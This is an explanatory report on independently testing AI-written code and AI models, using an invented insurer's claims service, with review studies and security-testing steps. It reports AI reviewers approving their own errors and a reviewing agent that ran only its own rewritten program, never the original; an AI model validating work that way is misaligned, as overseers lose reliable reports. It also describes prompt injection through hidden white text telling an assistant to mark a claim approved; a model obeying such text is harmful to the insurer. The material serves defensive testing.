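# Independent Testing of AI-Written Code and AI Models, and Monitoring for Attacks on Them

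## What is tested, what is monitored and why

Independent testing means that someone other than the maker checks AI-written code and AI models before people rely on them. Once the system is running, monitoring means continuously collecting and analyzing its records so that its owner notices an attack or failure in time to act.

Software companies employed testers, and security teams watched server logs, long before AI. But language models now write a large share of new code, either as suggestions to a programmer or while working as coding agents, which are language models with tools to read, edit, run and test code over many steps. Organisations have also begun to use trained models, whose behaviour nobody wrote line by line, in ordinary decisions such as whether to pay an insurance claim.

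### An insurer's claims service

An invented insurer, used here as an example, sells home and motor policies. Its coding agents wrote most of its claims service, a web program where customers file claims and upload documents. The service pays small claims automatically and calls two models for every claim. A fraud-scoring model, which the insurer trained on its own past claims, returns a number between 0 and 1. A language-model assistant, built on a general-purpose model that the insurer downloaded, reads the customer's letter and picks out the date, cause and amount of the loss. The insurer runs all of this on servers rented from a cloud company.

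The insurer's situation is close to a combination of two cases that security guidance already covers. *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which Sotiropoulos wrote for the UK government, works through one case in which a company trains an open-access model to detect fraudulent transactions, and another in which organisations build customer chatbots on another firm's language model.

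Independent testing and monitoring involve three jobs, done at different points in the system's life. Code testing starts whenever an agent proposes a change, perhaps many times a day, and should finish before anyone merges that change into the live program. Model validation happens before each model goes into use, and again when the insurer retrains the fraud model, replaces the assistant or starts selling a new kind of policy. Monitoring for attacks and failures begins the day the service opens and continues until the insurer shuts the service down.

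Testing the code and the model separately misses some faults. Suppose an agent tidies up the code and the service starts sending claim amounts to the fraud model in pence instead of pounds. The service still runs and passes its old tests, and the model still performs as well as before on the claims its assessors used. But every amount the model now receives is a hundred times too large, and the first sign of trouble may be a jump in fraud scores that only monitoring detects.

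### The basic terms

An assessor is a person, team, firm or AI system that tests something it did not make. How independent an assessor's errors, incentives and information must be of the maker's is a separate question.

Verification is checking that a thing meets its written specification. Under the insurer's specification, any claim above £5,000 goes to a human handler, so the assessor submits claims for £4,999, £5,000 and £5,001 and checks where each one goes. Validation is checking that a thing is fit for its intended use. The £5,000 rule might work exactly as written and still be a bad rule, because one storm could produce thousands of roof claims above £5,000, more than the handlers can process. Software can therefore pass verification and fail validation, and people who report that a system "passed testing" often don't make clear which they mean.

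A vulnerability is a flaw in code or configuration that an attacker can use. In the claims service, it might be a page that shows a claim's documents to anyone who types in the claim number, without checking that the claim belongs to the person logged in. A customer could then read a stranger's medical letters by changing one digit.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can copy it. The fraud model's weights are stored in a file on a rented server. A thief who steals that file can run the model on their own computer, adjust a false claim until the model gives it a low score, and then submit it.

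Any check that raises flags has two error rates. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless or correct items that it wrongly flags, and the miss rate is the share of real flaws or attacks that it fails to flag. Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 claims in a month, of which 200 are fraudulent, and the fraud model has a false alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 15%. The model catches 170 frauds, misses 30, and wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 honest claims. Investigators therefore open 660 files and find fraud in about one of every four. Most of the flagged claims are honest because the 5% false alarm rate applies to all the honest claims, which far outnumber the fraudulent ones.

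Any such rate comes from a sample, and a confidence interval expresses how far the sample might mislead. It is a range that an assessor calculates by a method which, over many repeated samples, would capture the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. For a measured rate p on n cases, the simplest formula is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If an assessor tests the fraud model on 200 known frauds and it misses 30, the measured miss rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 20%. A supplier's claim of a 12% miss rate is consistent with that result. With 2,000 known frauds and the same measured rate, the interval narrows to between 13.4% and 16.6%.

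### Why ordinary software testing is not enough

Ordinary testing depends on someone knowing the right answer in advance. The tester writes down an input and the output the specification requires, runs the program on that input, and compares the result with the required output. This works for the £5,000 rule.

The fraud model has no such specification, because machine learning, as Sotiropoulos describes it, improves at a task "by learning from data rather than following explicit instructions". No document lists the combinations of dates, amounts and garages that amount to fraud. If one existed, the insurer could have programmed those rules instead of training a model. The assessor therefore collects past claims that investigators have established as fraudulent or honest, keeps them from the people who trained the model, and counts the model's errors on them. This gives an error rate with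 an uncertainty interval, and somebody then has to decide whether the rate is good enough. The answers in the sample are also imperfect, since a fraud that nobody caught is recorded as an honest claim.

The assistant adds variation between runs. Language models usually choose each next word partly by chance, so the same letter can produce two different summaries. Suppose the assistant misreads the date on a certain letter in one run out of twenty. A tester who tries the letter once has a 95% chance of missing the error. Twenty independent runs give only a 64% chance of seeing it at least once, and it takes 59 runs to raise that chance above 95%.

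Researchers who study coding agents have the same problem. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) treat an agent's output as random and sample several solutions to each task. Once an agent has written a piece of code, though, that text is fixed, and the assessor can test it like any other program. A good result shows something about that piece of code and much less about what the same agent will write next.

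The fraud model also depends on data, so it can start making mistakes when the claims change, even if nobody has touched its files. A conventional program behaves differently when someone changes its code or settings. If the model was trained on claims from years with little hail, it may flag hundreds of legitimate roof claims after the first big hailstorm, because they are unlike anything in its training data.

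The security of the code that agents write also depends on the existing code they read. Sun and colleagues built 20 pairs of programming tasks from five real C and C++ projects. The two tasks in a pair were identical, except that similar code elsewhere in the project was more secure in one version than in the other. The share of secure solutions was on average 35.4% lower where the existing code was less secure. An insurer that tests its agents in a clean demonstration project would therefore learn rather little about how they behave in code it has accumulated over ten years.

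Ordinary tests still catch a great deal, but they have the same limit with AI-written code as they always had with handwritten code. Sun and colleagues note that a failure in their own security tests proves that a vulnerability exists, but a pass cannot rule one out.

### Malicious and environmental threats

Once the service is live, the insurer has to identify what could harm it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a scheme for this well before language models. Its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) sorts threat sources into four types.

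| Source | What it covers | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | People, groups or states that seek to exploit the organisation's dependence on its computers | A fraud ring files small test claims to learn which ones score low |
| Accidental | Mistakes by users and administrators in their everyday work | An administrator restores last year's fraud model by mistake |
| Structural | Equipment, software, cooling or power supplies that fail through age, exhaustion or conditions beyond their limits | A worn memory chip corrupts some of the scores |
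| Environmental | Disasters, and outages of outside infrastructure that the organisation does not control | A flood cuts power to the district where the servers stand |

Under NIST's guide, analysts rate an adversary's capability, intent and targeting. For the other three types of threat, they rate only the range of effects, meaning how much of the system the event would affect. Adversaries also respond to defences by waiting, choosing an easier target or changing their method, which the guide calls threat shifting. A temperature alarm that worked last summer will probably work next summer because heat does not adapt to it, but a fraud ring that a detector caught last year may have learned what to avoid.

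The source of a threat is often hard to identify at first. NIST gives the example of a server that goes offline, which could be caused by a flood of hostile traffic, a malicious administrator, an honest administrator's error, a hardware fault or a power failure. The insurer's first alert, that claims are not going through, would look much the same in all five cases.

Renting servers blurs the line between NIST's structural and environmental types. NIST counts an organisation's own failed cooling as structural, so a cooling failure at the cloud company is structural for that company. It is closer to environmental for the insurer, which cannot touch the equipment and may not even see the temperature readings. The environmental type also includes bombing, which is deliberate.

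For someone who runs a model, it is more useful to separate malicious threats, which involve an attacker, from harm that does not. An environmental threat, in this wider sense, is harm to a model from its surroundings without an attacker. It includes heat, power loss and hardware faults, whoever owns the hardware. It also includes changed input conditions, such as the hailstorm, which the 2012 table does not list. Honest mistakes by staff do not involve an attacker either, although in the records they can look very like the work of a hostile insider.

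Some authors use "environmental attack" differently, to mean hostile text or signs placed where a model will read them. For example, a claimant might use white type on a white page, which a human handler would not see, to tell the assistant to report the claim as already approved. "Environmental" here describes where the text is placed. Classified by cause, the attack is a malicious threat. It is usually called prompt injection, meaning text supplied as data that a model follows as an instruction.

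### How much code AI writes, and who reviews it

The highest figures come from AI companies describing themselves, which have an interest in showing that the tools work and unusually good access to them. Google's *Cloud Next '26* (2026) reports that AI generates, and engineers approve, 75% of new code at Google, up from 50% the previous autumn. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's Claude models had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase as of May 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

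Surveys of ordinary developers give lower numbers. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, conducted between May and July. On average, they said that agents fully wrote about 47% of their code, and that they wrote 38% with some AI help and 27% with none. (The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents picked ranges.) Only about 22% relied on agents for more than 80% of their code. In a companion post on the same survey, JetBrains (2026) reported that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily.

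Other figures are harder to compare. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) sets Google's number beside two surveys. In one by the code-checking company Sonar, 979 respondents estimated that AI generated or significantly assisted 42% of their 2025 code. In one for the software company New Relic, 67% of 200 managers put their organisation's share between 51% and 75%. Both surveys drew on people or firms already using AI, and each asked about something different, so EconoTimes warns that averaging them would not give an industry share. The lowest recent figure is 26.9% of production code, for November 2025 to February 2026. Lenz's *What percentage of code is written by AI in 2026?* (2026) attributes it to a ShiftMag analysis of 4.2 million developers and describes it as a direct measurement. The figure is second-hand, and the period it covers ends before the JetBrains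 survey began. Together, these figures suggest that AI writes between a quarter and a half of new code across the industry, and more than half at a few leading firms.

Developers appear to review most AI-generated code before merging it, but often without understanding every detail. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a November survey by LeadDev of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. In the survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. However, 58% said they understood the intent of AI-generated changes but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Only 14% said they worked under clearly defined and consistently applied standards for these reviews. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits if human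 reviewers appear overloaded.

Sonar, which also sells checking tools, found that 96% of developers do not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always check it before committing it (recording it in the project's history). This can be consistent with the 82%, because a colleague may review the code later, when it is merged, even if its author did not check it. Sonar's finding suggests that for much of the code, the colleague is the first person to check it carefully.

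Work records provide better evidence of the strain. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using 300 million logged events such as code changes and calendar entries. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. The firms did produce more code, but the extra checking offset part of the gain in speed.

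One way to shorten the queue is to have coding agents review code. Kerner reports that 47% of respondents' organisations in the LeadDev survey rely on coding agents to review the code that those same agents wrote. If the insurer does this, an agent that got the £5,000 rule wrong when it wrote the claims service may well make the same mistake when it reviews the code.

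## Choosing an independent assessor, human or AI

Instead of letting an agent review its own work, the insurer can ask a colleague of the developer who runs the agent, a separate team inside the company, an outside firm, or another AI system. Each would be independent of the agent in some ways but not in others.

### Three kinds of independence

The engineering association IEEE (2005) divides independence into three parts in its standard on software verification and validation. Technical independence means that the assessors took no part in development and work out for themselves what the problem is and how the system solves it. They also use their own test tools, or check any shared tools for faults that could hide errors in the software. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation decides what to test, how and when, and can report its findings to management without the developers'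 approval. Financial independence means that the developers do not control the assessors' budget, so they cannot spend it when their own project runs late.

IEEE (2025) has since published a newer edition of the standard, and NASA's *SWE-141*, the space agency's current rule on independent verification, relies on the same three kinds. The 2005 text also grades five common arrangements, which would look roughly like this at the insurer:

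| IEEE's name | At the insurer | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | The risk department hires an outside firm | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | The main contractor builds the service and also picks the firm that tests it | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | An outside firm's testers sit in on the developers' daily reviews | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
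| Internal | A test team inside the software department | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | A colleague on the same team | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

A colleague is the quickest choice and already knows the system. But a colleague who heard somebody misdescribe the £5,000 rule in a meeting will probably accept code that makes the same mistake.

A separate internal team keeps most of that knowledge and is somewhat independent of the developers. IEEE warns that such a team may share the developers' assumptions and tools, feel pressure from its peers to go easy, and give up money and time to keep development on schedule. The insurer can reduce the last two problems by having the team report to its head of risk. The team also needs enough standing to get changes made, which is part of what banking guidance calls effective challenge.

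An outside firm has the freshest view. NASA reports that new analysts with new tools found serious problems in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station well after both began operating, even though the agency's best engineers had worked on them. But outsiders cost more, and they need access to the system's internals and time to learn how it works. They are also less independent than they look if the head of claims software chooses them, pays them and decides whether to rehire them.

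An AI reviewer costs well under a dollar for a small change, can check every change within minutes, and has no career to protect. But if the developers write its instructions, decide what it sees and decide which of its warnings count, the review has little managerial independence, whichever model they use. The review's technical independence depends on whether the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code.

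### Why shared errors matter

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws. If their errors are independent, a flaw that gets past one of them has a 20% chance of getting past the other, so both miss 4%. Reviewers who learned from the same material tend to miss the same flaws, however. Let p be each reviewer's miss rate and ρ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same flaws. The share that both miss is

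p² + ρp(1 − p).

The p² term is the chance that both reviewers would miss a flaw if their misses were independent, and the rest comes from the overlap. With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the total is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12%. Out of 100 flaws, the first reviewer misses 20, and the second catches only eight of those, instead of 16 without the overlap.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a test in which nine AI models sorted 1,000 items into categories. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. At the average value, two reviewers who each miss 20% of flaws would both miss about 10% of them. A panel of k judges with average correlation ρ is roughly equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges, so these nine were equivalent to about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas the expected number would have been less than one if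 their errors had been independent. The insurer can't assume that the 0.39 also applies to code review, but it would be unwise to assume zero.

### The same model in a fresh session

People often confuse two ways of making an AI reviewer more independent. One is to use the same model in a fresh session, with no record of the conversation in which it wrote the code. The other is to use a different model. A fresh session removes the conclusions the model reached while writing the code, but not the gaps in what it learned in training.

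*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested both across 900 review sessions. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work (ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each, 150 in all. Claude and three models from other companies reviewed the work under ten arrangements. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors a reviewer found with the share of its findings that were right.

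The fresh session made little difference. Claude scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the conversation where it had done the writing, a gap that could easily be due to chance. When Song asked for a second round of review in the same conversation, the score fell to 21.7%, significantly below the fresh session's score. A fresh session is therefore a sensible default, though it doesn't provide much independence.

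*Articulate but Wrong* (Reddy, Lolla and Sanku, 2026) shows that models checking their own work this way can miss many of their errors. Reddy and colleagues asked 11 models to update 60 short functions from Python 2 to Python 3, using three wordings of the request. Twenty of the functions contained traps. For example, dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2 but 2.5 in Python 3, so an updated function can run without an error and return a different number. The models changed the behaviour of the trap functions in 262 of 660 attempts. In a separate call, each model was then given the old and new code, without being told who had written the new version, and asked whether the behaviour was the same. The models approved 83 of the 262 changes, or 31.7%.

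Five models approved between 21% and 100% of their own errors, and the other six approved none. A model that rejected everything would also approve none, so a low miss rate means little without the false alarm rate. The model that approved all of its errors sometimes explained correctly that the two versions of Python divide differently, but still concluded that the result had not changed.

Two other studies from 2026 suggest that any preference models have for their own work explains little. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) had four models write texts under rules that a program could check, such as using only capital letters. When a text broke a rule, the researchers offered a correction that the program had confirmed, both to the model that wrote the text, in its original conversation, and to a different model.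 Over 85 drafts, the models that wrote the texts rejected 15.3% of these valid corrections and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7) gives no sign that models reject corrections to their own texts more often, although the study could have missed a small effect.

*Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) tested whether models prefer their own code. Each model saw two solutions to a problem, one of them its own, without being told who wrote them. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked its own solution over DeepSeek-V3's 75.2% of the time, while a neutral model picked Claude's 63.4% of the time. This was the only clear self-preference in the study, and it disappeared when comments, explanatory notes and the original variable names were removed. Claude Haiku also tended to pick the better-documented solution when neither was its own. Stripping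 comments before a review takes little effort, so the insurer could do it anyway, but most of the models in both studies were small or mid-tier.

If favoring its own work is a minor factor, a model more likely approves its own error because it still has the misunderstanding that caused it. A different model may have the same misunderstanding. Reddy and colleagues found a small set of functions that at least eight of the 11 models got wrong, but they did not test whether the models would have caught each other's errors.

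### A different model

Song tested a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. One fresh-session review by Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors, and one by GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two Claude reviews together found 64, or 42.7%. The mixed pair's 14-point advantage has a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 22 points.

The mixed pair's misses were still far from independent. The two reviewers missed 65 of the same errors, compared with about 54 expected if each had missed errors independently at the same rate. These counts imply a correlation of about 0.31, a little below the average for the nine judges.

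The mixed pair's advantage may be at least partly due to GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, since it alone found as many errors as two Claude reviews did. On the 29 pieces of work where no session failed, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a gap that could be chance. Song had one writer and only one reviewing model at each level of capability, so whenever the reviewer changed, its skill changed too. Separating the effect of skill from the effect of using a different model would take models of similar skill that review both their own and each other's work.

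There are other reasons to treat the 14 points with care. Claude found 56, 37 and 29 errors in three fresh-session runs, and the headline comparison uses the best run. The work was in Korean, but Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in that run in English. The program that matched findings to planted errors used Korean keywords, so it may have missed some matches. On the ten Python modules alone, Claude averaged 40.7% in a fresh session and GPT-5.4 averaged 37.2%, though GPT-5.4 did much better on the tutorials. For an insurer that mainly wants its code checked, the case for a second model is weaker than the headline comparison suggests.

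An assessor's capability clearly matters. In Song's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from a different company, did no better than Claude did reviewing its own work. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, found that a weaker reviewer can make code significantly worse. They tested every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both since superseded, as writer and reviewer on 116 programming problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run any code, and had to return a complete program.

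GPT-5.5 alone solved 71.6% of the problems. Claude's review raised that to 89.7%, and GPT-5.5's review of its own drafts raised it to 84.5%, so most of the gain came from having any second look. Claude alone solved 91.4%, and no pairing did better. Claude's review of its own drafts left that figure unchanged, while GPT-5.5's review lowered it to 82.8% because it repaired three of Claude's programs but broke 13 that had worked. Claude's review of GPT-5.5's drafts cost about $1.40 for each extra problem solved, and GPT-5.5's self-review cost about $0.95.

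Like Song, Xiang and colleagues cannot say how much of this comes from the pairing and how much from Claude being stronger. Either way, the insurer should choose a reviewer at least as capable as the writer and have it report flaws instead of replacing the code.

### How often AI reviewers are right

A reviewer that often rejects correct code wastes the time it was supposed to save. An earlier 2026 study by Jin and Chen found very high false alarm rates, which rose further when the reviewer had to explain its verdict and propose a fix. Farrag (2026) repeated the study in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* with six newer models, mostly the small, fast versions of their families. The models received short programs, each with a written requirement, and judged whether each program met its requirement.

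| False alarm rate | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, after an audit of the labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, after a search for remaining bugs | 3.7% | 5.9% |

Most of the drop comes between the top two rows, where the scoring is the same. The models, their settings and the set-up all changed between the studies, so nobody can say which change mattered most.

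The lower rows show the effect of wrong labels. In one of the three collections of programs, the released test code defined its checks but never ran them, so any program that loaded counted as verified. That collection listed 533 pairs of programs but only 91 different tasks. Eight programs labelled "correct" failed stronger tests. They appeared 46 times, and a reviewer could lose marks each time it rejected one. The audited row also adds Java programs and a stricter way of reading the answers. Farrag then looked for inputs that would break the programs the reviewers had rejected, and eventually found 79 "correct" programs that failed on a valid input, which meant the benchmark had been counting valid rejections as false alarms. Because the search concentrated on rejected programs, the bottom row may be slightly too low. The same errors probably affected Jin and Chen's figures, but Farrag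 could not measure by how much.

The reviewers accepted only 1.0% of buggy programs when they gave just a verdict, and 0.8% when they also gave an explanation and a fix.

If 10 of 100 submitted programs have a bug, a verdict-only reviewer flags 9.9 of them on average, plus 3.7% of the 90 correct programs, which is 3.3 false alarms. A reviewer that also explains and fixes bugs flags the same 9.9, but with 5.9% of the correct programs, or 5.3 false alarms. Its explanations point to the actual bug in nearly every case, according to AI judges whose judgments no human checked, and 9.2 of its fixes pass the task's tests. About a third of this reviewer's flags are wrong, but that share falls to about 12% if 30 of the 100 programs have bugs. With the rates from the audited labels, before the search for remaining bugs, the 10-bug case would have 14.4 false alarms, and most flags would be wrong.

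The explanation seems worth two extra false alarms if a person will read the review, but it doesn't help an automatic gate that uses only the verdict. The proposed fixes need review before anyone applies them, because 17.5% of those for programs labelled correct broke the program or would not run.

Stronger models raised fewer false alarms. When asked to explain and fix, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the programs that the audited labels marked correct, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. Permission to run code did not obviously help. Farrag also tried a coding agent built on GPT-6.2 Astra, which accepted none of 157 buggy programs but rejected 18.2% of 143 correct ones. In 168 of the 171 reviews where it ran commands, the agent ran only its own rewritten version of the program, never the original. An insurer that lets its reviewer run code should check which code it runs.

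Song's reviewers found fewer than half of the planted errors and Farrag's found 99% of the bugs, but the tasks were very different. Farrag's models judged one short function against a written requirement, and each bug made a test fail. Song's older models had to list everything wrong with a longer piece of work, including missing features. A change that touches twenty files in the insurer's old claims code is probably closer to Song's task.

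### Reviewing without a specification

Zietsman (2026) raises a more basic objection to AI review. If nobody has written down what the code should do, the reviewer has only the code, and can at best confirm that it is internally consistent. Using a model from another company doesn't solve this, because it has no record of the intended behaviour either. Zietsman recommends first writing executable specifications, which are examples of required behaviour that a computer can run as tests, and keeping AI review for matters such as design that those examples cannot capture.

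Zietsman tested the idea with planted bugs that violated only the conventions of a particular trade. Four models, two of them from the Claude family, reviewed each of five functions five times without a specification. All four caught an error in electricity billing every time, but none ever caught a breach of the rule on which medical codes can serve as a main diagnosis. In a function that swapped the reserve fuel times for jets and piston aircraft, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended the swapped values in all five runs, while Gemini caught the swap in all five. The executable specifications caught every bug, but whoever wrote them already knew where the bugs were.

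A model reviewing code also brings general knowledge from its training, so these results do not support the claim that a reviewer only checks the code against itself. In an earlier round, Claude noticed in all five runs that an insurance premium function wrongly assumed every year has 365 days. Song's results also suggest this, because withholding the original request from GPT-5.4 changed its score by only 0.2 points.

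But that knowledge covers only what is widely published. The £5,000 rule is in the insurer's own documents, so if an agent typed £50,000 instead, the code would look reasonable to any model that had not seen the rule. Using a different model or an unbriefed outside firm wouldn't help. Zietsman is right on this point, and the remedy is to give every reviewer the written requirement.

A specification alone does not make a review reliable. The models in the Python study could see the old code, which defined the required behaviour exactly, but they still approved almost a third of their own errors. Running both versions on 5 and 2 would have exposed the difference. Specifications can also be wrong. One of the tasks Farrag examined asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input, and gives 4 as the answer for 5, although 4 factorial is 24, which is not divisible by 5. An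 assessor who only checks code against that text will require it to return the wrong answer.

### Matching independence to the stakes

Engineers usually require more independence when a failure would do more harm. IEEE reserves the classical arrangement mainly for software whose failure could kill people or cause significant social or financial loss. NASA requires independent verification for human spaceflight, for any project that costs more than $1 billion over its life, and for some cheaper ones. A chapter from the National Academies Press advises broader checks when an undiscovered error would have worse consequences, and warns that managers facing deadlines and tight budgets are under pressure to do the opposite.

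The formula for shared errors gives a rough way to price this. If a share f of changes contains a flaw, an undiscovered flaw costs C, and both reviewers miss a share p, then adding the second reviewer saves on average

f × C × p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

per change. Suppose one change in ten has a flaw, each reviewer misses 20%, and an undiscovered flaw costs the insurer £2,000. A second reviewer saves £32 per change if its errors are independent and £16 if the correlation is 0.5. Another AI review costs so little that it pays either way, provided its false alarms don't eat up the saving. An hour of a colleague's time at £60 pays only if an undiscovered flaw costs more than £3,750, even with independent errors.

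Averages are a poor guide to rare disasters, so the insurer also needs minimum levels. The levels below are a matter of judgement, and the insurer should adjust them as it learns which flaws its reviewers miss.

| If an undetected error would | Example | Minimum assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Be cheap and easy to reverse | Wording on a help page | An AI reviewer in a fresh session, with the written requirement, alongside the usual tests |
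| Cost some customers time or money | A new field on the claim form | A different AI model at least as capable as the writer, and a colleague who reads the change |
| Expose private records or misdirect many payments | Login checks, the £5,000 rule | A separate internal team that writes its own tests and reports outside the software department |
| Cause harm or losses that the insurer could not undo | The first release of automatic payments | An outside firm that the developers neither direct nor pay |

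The insurer should pick the row based on the worst plausible result of an error, not the size of the change. An edit that changes one digit of the £5,000 rule goes to the internal team.

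## Testing AI-written code for security flaws

Whichever assessor the insurer chooses, security testing works best in a fixed order, with quick automatic checks before slow manual ones. The steps catch different flaws, so a clean result from one doesn't justify skipping the next.

### Rank the code by what it can touch

The assessor lists the parts of the claims service and notes whether strangers can send data to each one, which records it can read, what it can change and what payments it can make. Login, document upload and payments rank highest, and the help page ranks lowest. Code that looks harmless can be ranked too low. For example, if the payment code relies on a small function that converts dates, that function needs the same rank as payments. A serious flaw in a low-ranked file is a sign that the assessor missed such a link.

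The list should include the files that set up servers, which agents also write. *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026) gave cloud and deployment code a security score of 40.5%, compared with 60.8% for typical AI-generated code.

### Scan for secrets

A secret is a password, private key or access token that lets its holder into another system. Agents sometimes leave one in the code after getting a test to work. A secret scanner looks for the known formats of secrets and for long, random-looking strings. It should search the project's whole history, because a key deleted last month is still in the older versions. Some hits are harmless identifiers. If a key is real, the insurer has to cancel it, because anyone who copied it could still use it after the line is deleted.

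AI agents aren't obviously worse than people at keeping passwords and keys out of code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found text resembling a password or key written into the code in 0.9% of agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and 2.2% of people's.

Scanners miss passwords that look like ordinary words, and secrets that appear only when the program runs. Secure Code Warrior, a company that sells training in secure coding, evaluated 1,760 complete codebases and found that the most common weakness was writing sensitive information into log files (Bushell-Embling, 2026, *AI generated code found to produce predictable weaknesses*). The assessor should also read some logs from a test run, because a leaked key may otherwise go unnoticed until someone uses it to log in.

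### Check every imported package

Programs import packages, which are ready-made pieces of code from public registries. Language models sometimes import a package that doesn't exist, because its name resembles the names of real packages. Suppose an agent working on the claims service imports "claims-pdf-reader", a made-up name. If nobody has registered that name, the installation fails and the developer notices.

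An attacker can exploit this with a technique that security researchers call slopsquatting. The attacker gives popular models many ordinary programming requests and collects the package names in their answers. Some of those names will be missing from the registry, and the ones that recur are the most useful to the attacker, because other people's agents will probably produce them too. The attacker registers one and uploads a package that steals keys, though it may also do what its name suggests. The next agent that invents the name installs the attacker's package. Many installation tools run a package's setup script immediately, so the theft can happen before anyone starts the program.

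Once the attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and the tests may pass, so checking that a package exists is not enough. The assessor should find the intended package through the library's official documentation, then compare the publisher, the source code and the release history. A package that appeared three weeks ago needs a person's approval. The insurer can keep a list of approved packages that records each one's exact version and checksum (a number calculated from the file's contents), and block agents from installing anything else. A separate scan compares those versions with public lists of known vulnerabilities. These checks offer little protection if an attacker has taken over a genuine package.

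### Run static analysis

Static analysis examines code without running it. The most useful kind traces data from where it enters the program to where it could do damage. Suppose the claims service builds a database query by pasting in whatever a customer types into a search box. A customer who types database commands instead of a name can change the query and read everybody's claims. This is called SQL injection, and a static analyser reports the path from the search box to the query.

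Static analysis reaches code that tests rarely run, but it finds only what its rules describe. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) tested six common tools on AI-written programs containing 90 flaws that Blain and Noiseux's own tool had proved mathematically. The six caught two. That 97.8% miss rate does not apply to static analysis in general, because the flaws were mainly arithmetic overflows, in which a number grows too large for its storage and wraps round to a small one. A program can then set aside too little memory. The proofs assumed 32-bit arithmetic and let the number take any value. In a real program, an earlier check may limit the number, and a multiplication that overflows in 32 bits often can't on a 64-bit server. Blain and Noiseux also founded the company behind the tool that produced the proofs. Even so, the result is a good reason to fuzz code that manages its own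 memory.

An analyser may also report no findings because it skipped files it could not read. To check, the assessor can add a known flaw to a copy of the code and see whether the analyser reports it.

### Attack the running program

In dynamic testing, the assessor attacks a running copy of the service that contains only fake customers, sending it the inputs an attacker would try. A database error on the page, an unusually slow reply, or a script that runs in another test customer's browser suggests that an attack worked. Dynamic testing also catches bad server settings that are not in the program's code.

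A good test leaves little doubt about whether the attack succeeded. Sun and colleagues checked whether an application would read files outside its own folder by planting a marker file elsewhere and trying to reach it. They also found that one flaw can hide another. In one application, a missing permission check exposed the data, so the test for badly protected credentials never triggered. The assessor should therefore repeat the tests after each fix.

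Dynamic testing misses flaws on pages the tester never reaches and flaws that appear only after an unusual sequence of steps, such as reopening a claim after the service has paid it.

### Fuzz the code that reads files

A fuzzer sends a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watches for crashes. Modern fuzzers usually keep any input that reaches a new part of the code and alter it further, which takes them gradually deeper into the program. Engineers add memory checks that stop the program at its first invalid read or write. When the program crashes or hangs, the fuzzer saves the input so a developer can reproduce the fault. The insurer's best target for fuzzing is the code that opens uploaded photos and PDFs, especially if it is written in C or C++.

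Fuzzing mostly misses flaws that don't cause a crash, such as showing a customer a stranger's medical letter. A long run without crashes is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a million independent random inputs cause no crash, the true crash rate is, with 95% confidence, below about three in a million. But an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random, and needs only one that works. The assessor should report how long the fuzzer ran and how much of the code it reached.

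### Inspect access control by hand

Access control limits what each user can see and do. Automatic tools are bad at testing it because a page that shows the wrong customer's claim looks just like one that shows the right customer's, and they can't be told apart without the insurer's rules on who may see which claim.

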